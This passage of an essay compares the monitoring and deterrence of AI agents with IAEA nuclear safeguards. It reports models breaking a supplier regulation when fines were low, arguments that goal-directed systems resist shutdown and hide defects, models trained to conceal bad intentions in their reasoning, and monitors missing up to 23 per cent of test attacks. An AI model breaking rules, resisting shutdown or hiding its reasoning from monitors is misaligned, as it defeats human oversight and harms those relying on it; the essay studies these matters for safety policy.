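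*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether penalties affect AI models' choices. Twelve models had to buy printer toner for a company under a regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten models always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 per cent of the time. Its compliance returned to 100 per cent when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Five models always complied, even with the small fine.

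Gemini's choices fit a simple deterrence calculation. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a $2,400 fine could deter a violation only if it was certain, while a $7,200 fine would be enough if the chance of paying it was more than one in three. But the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows that some models weigh penalties on behalf of the company they work for, not that they have something to lose themselves. It also shows that a weak penalty can be worse than none, because a model may treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

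Other experiments give conflicting results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime fell as the stated punishment became more severe. But the AI agents were playing people, so the result may show only that they can imitate how people respond to punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared agents with people in a game where players could punish each other. People contributed about twelve more tokens in the final round when punishment was available than when it was not, while the agents contributed slightly fewer.

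Shutdown could penalize an agent whose goal outlasts a single task, because the agent could no longer pursue that goal. Retraining might also penalize it, if it replaced the goal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) takes this argument furthest, claiming that even a superintelligent system that cared nothing for people would buy what it needed instead of stealing it if people could credibly threaten to limit its electricity or computing power. The argument assumes that the system is too weak to escape the sanction and that people would find it worth imposing.

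Arbel and colleagues emphasise that the sanction also has to reach the right agent. If a thousand copies have the same goal and a company shuts one down, the other 999 can keep pursuing it. They propose a new kind of corporation that people would own and AI agents would run. It would hold the computing power and money the agents needed, so the agents would lose resources if it had to pay damages. An agent working inside an ordinary company has nothing comparable to lose.

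Giving agents something to lose could also backfire. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a prediction in the technical literature that a sufficiently goal-directed system will resist shutdown, since almost any goal is easier to achieve by continuing to run. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might conceal its defects. Shutdown can therefore deter only agents that mind it, and those agents have a reason to hide their defects. It would be unwise to create such agents to satisfy the deterrence condition.

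Retraining and restrictions can still be useful even if they don't deter agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions such as taking away an agent's tools or cutting it off from other agents, which limit what the agent can do whether or not it cares about being sanctioned. Retraining can make the next version less likely to misbehave, but it can also backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning learned to hide those intentions and kept misbehaving.

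If penalties do not deter agents, monitoring is useful only for the harm it prevents. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring in this way, as a means of triggering automatic safeguards or human review. A given detection probability is then less valuable because it no longer discourages attempts. Suppose ten parties are tempted to steal something and a monitor detects 90 per cent of attempts in time to stop them. Nothing is stolen if the risk of being caught deters all ten, but if it deters none of them, one theft succeeds on average. Late detection also becomes less useful, because a violation can be penalised months later but harm has to be stopped before it happens.

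This objection doesn't affect the invented company's target, which was based on the losses the company could tolerate and not on any penalty. But the company can't justify a low detection probability by arguing that even a modest risk of detection would deter its agents. Deterrence may still work on the company itself, because a regulator that fined developers for neglecting their monitors would be dealing with people who do weigh penalties.

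### Test attacks and real ones

An inspector who opens an empty plutonium container can tell that it is empty, regardless of who emptied it or why, so the probability of detection can be calculated from the number of containers opened. A monitor of AI agents has to recognise harmful behaviour in records that vary widely, and the only way to measure how often it succeeds is to test it on examples, most of them constructed.

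The way developers construct test attacks can determine whether a monitor meets its detection target. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on the method that generated them. With a miss rate of 0.2 per cent, the monitor would easily meet a 99 per cent target for a harm that takes one action, but with a miss rate of 23 per cent it would fail even a 90 per cent target.

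More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because the confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test results but not for differences between test attacks and real ones. In the earlier calculation, a company that ran 299 test attacks without a miss could rule out a miss rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. If it happened to use the method with the 0.2 per cent miss rate, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of passing. It could then report a miss rate below 1 per cent even though real attacks might resemble the ones its monitor misses 23 per cent of the time.

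A cautious company could construct attacks in several ways and report the worst result, much as nuclear inspectors plan for the scheme they are least likely to discover. But the worst result in a set of tests may not be the worst possible one, and according to AISI, showing that constructed attacks are representative is an unsolved problem.

A measured detection rate can also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A change of government does not invalidate a physical measurement of plutonium, but a company that replaces the model behind its agents should treat its old detection rate as provisional until it has repeated the tests.

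### Where agents are easier to inspect

A company that runs its own agents has several advantages over the IAEA, one of which is that it can record everything they do. At the store with 400 containers, inspectors could test only a sample. Software could check the equivalent of all 400, so nothing would be missed because it was left out of the sample. The monitor could still misclassify what it checked, but it would avoid the sampling problem that nuclear statisticians worked on in the 1970s.

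Complete records also let a company correct its mistakes. When it learns of a new type of attack, it can search everything its agents did in the past year, as Anthropic did after it discovered that its models had reached the internet. A nuclear inspector can review old film, but cannot find out what a container weighed if nobody weighed it at the time.

Companies don't always take advantage of this. Besides the missing monitor in the Hugging Face case, Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training or test runs behind two other disclosures.

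Tests are also much easier to repeat with AI agents. A company can run the same agent from the same starting point many times, with and without a particular safeguard, and measure the difference, whereas no inspectorate could ask a government to divert plutonium several hundred times. Vaid ran more than 20,000 agent sessions and could show agents the same cheat while changing only its label. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, partly for experiments, in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

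Finally, the company doesn't need a government's permission to inspect or stop its agents. That advantage does not extend to outside evaluators, or to agents that work on other firms' systems.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear safeguards concern states and companies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because nobody would need a government's permission to build one, and voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible. Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, an inventory of data-centre hardware is rated the least feasible, because it would require an authority with the power to demand it.

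There is some support for borrowing the IAEA's tools to monitor AI agents, but not its numbers. The tools that transfer most easily never depended on measuring nuclear material. One example is a database of public documents, which has no significant quantity and no detection probability that anyone can calculate.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the wider comparison. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few countries could keep from the rest. They also argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Brundage disagrees about scarcity, arguing that the most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer in Taiwan and one Dutch company that makes the machines it uses, while nine countries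 already have nuclear weapons.

The dispute about chips matters little for a monitor inside a company. The company needs to control what its own agents can reach, which it can do with passwords and permissions, rather than keep AI from spreading. The other two objections still apply. Because agents have so many legitimate uses, harmful work can look like ordinary work, which increases false alarms. And if harm rises gradually, the company has to choose a cut-off itself, because physics doesn't determine one.

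Brundage favours an IAEA for AI but thinks it would be insufficient, partly because of what he calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the largest data centres, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature that was slowing its research. If that feature were a monitor on the company's agents, an outside evaluator would need a way to confirm that it was still running, as well as a measure of how well it had performed in tests.

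Daley calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". His example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how hard it was to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it would accept. Daley expects the same dispute over limits on AI training, where negotiators would have to agree on how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.
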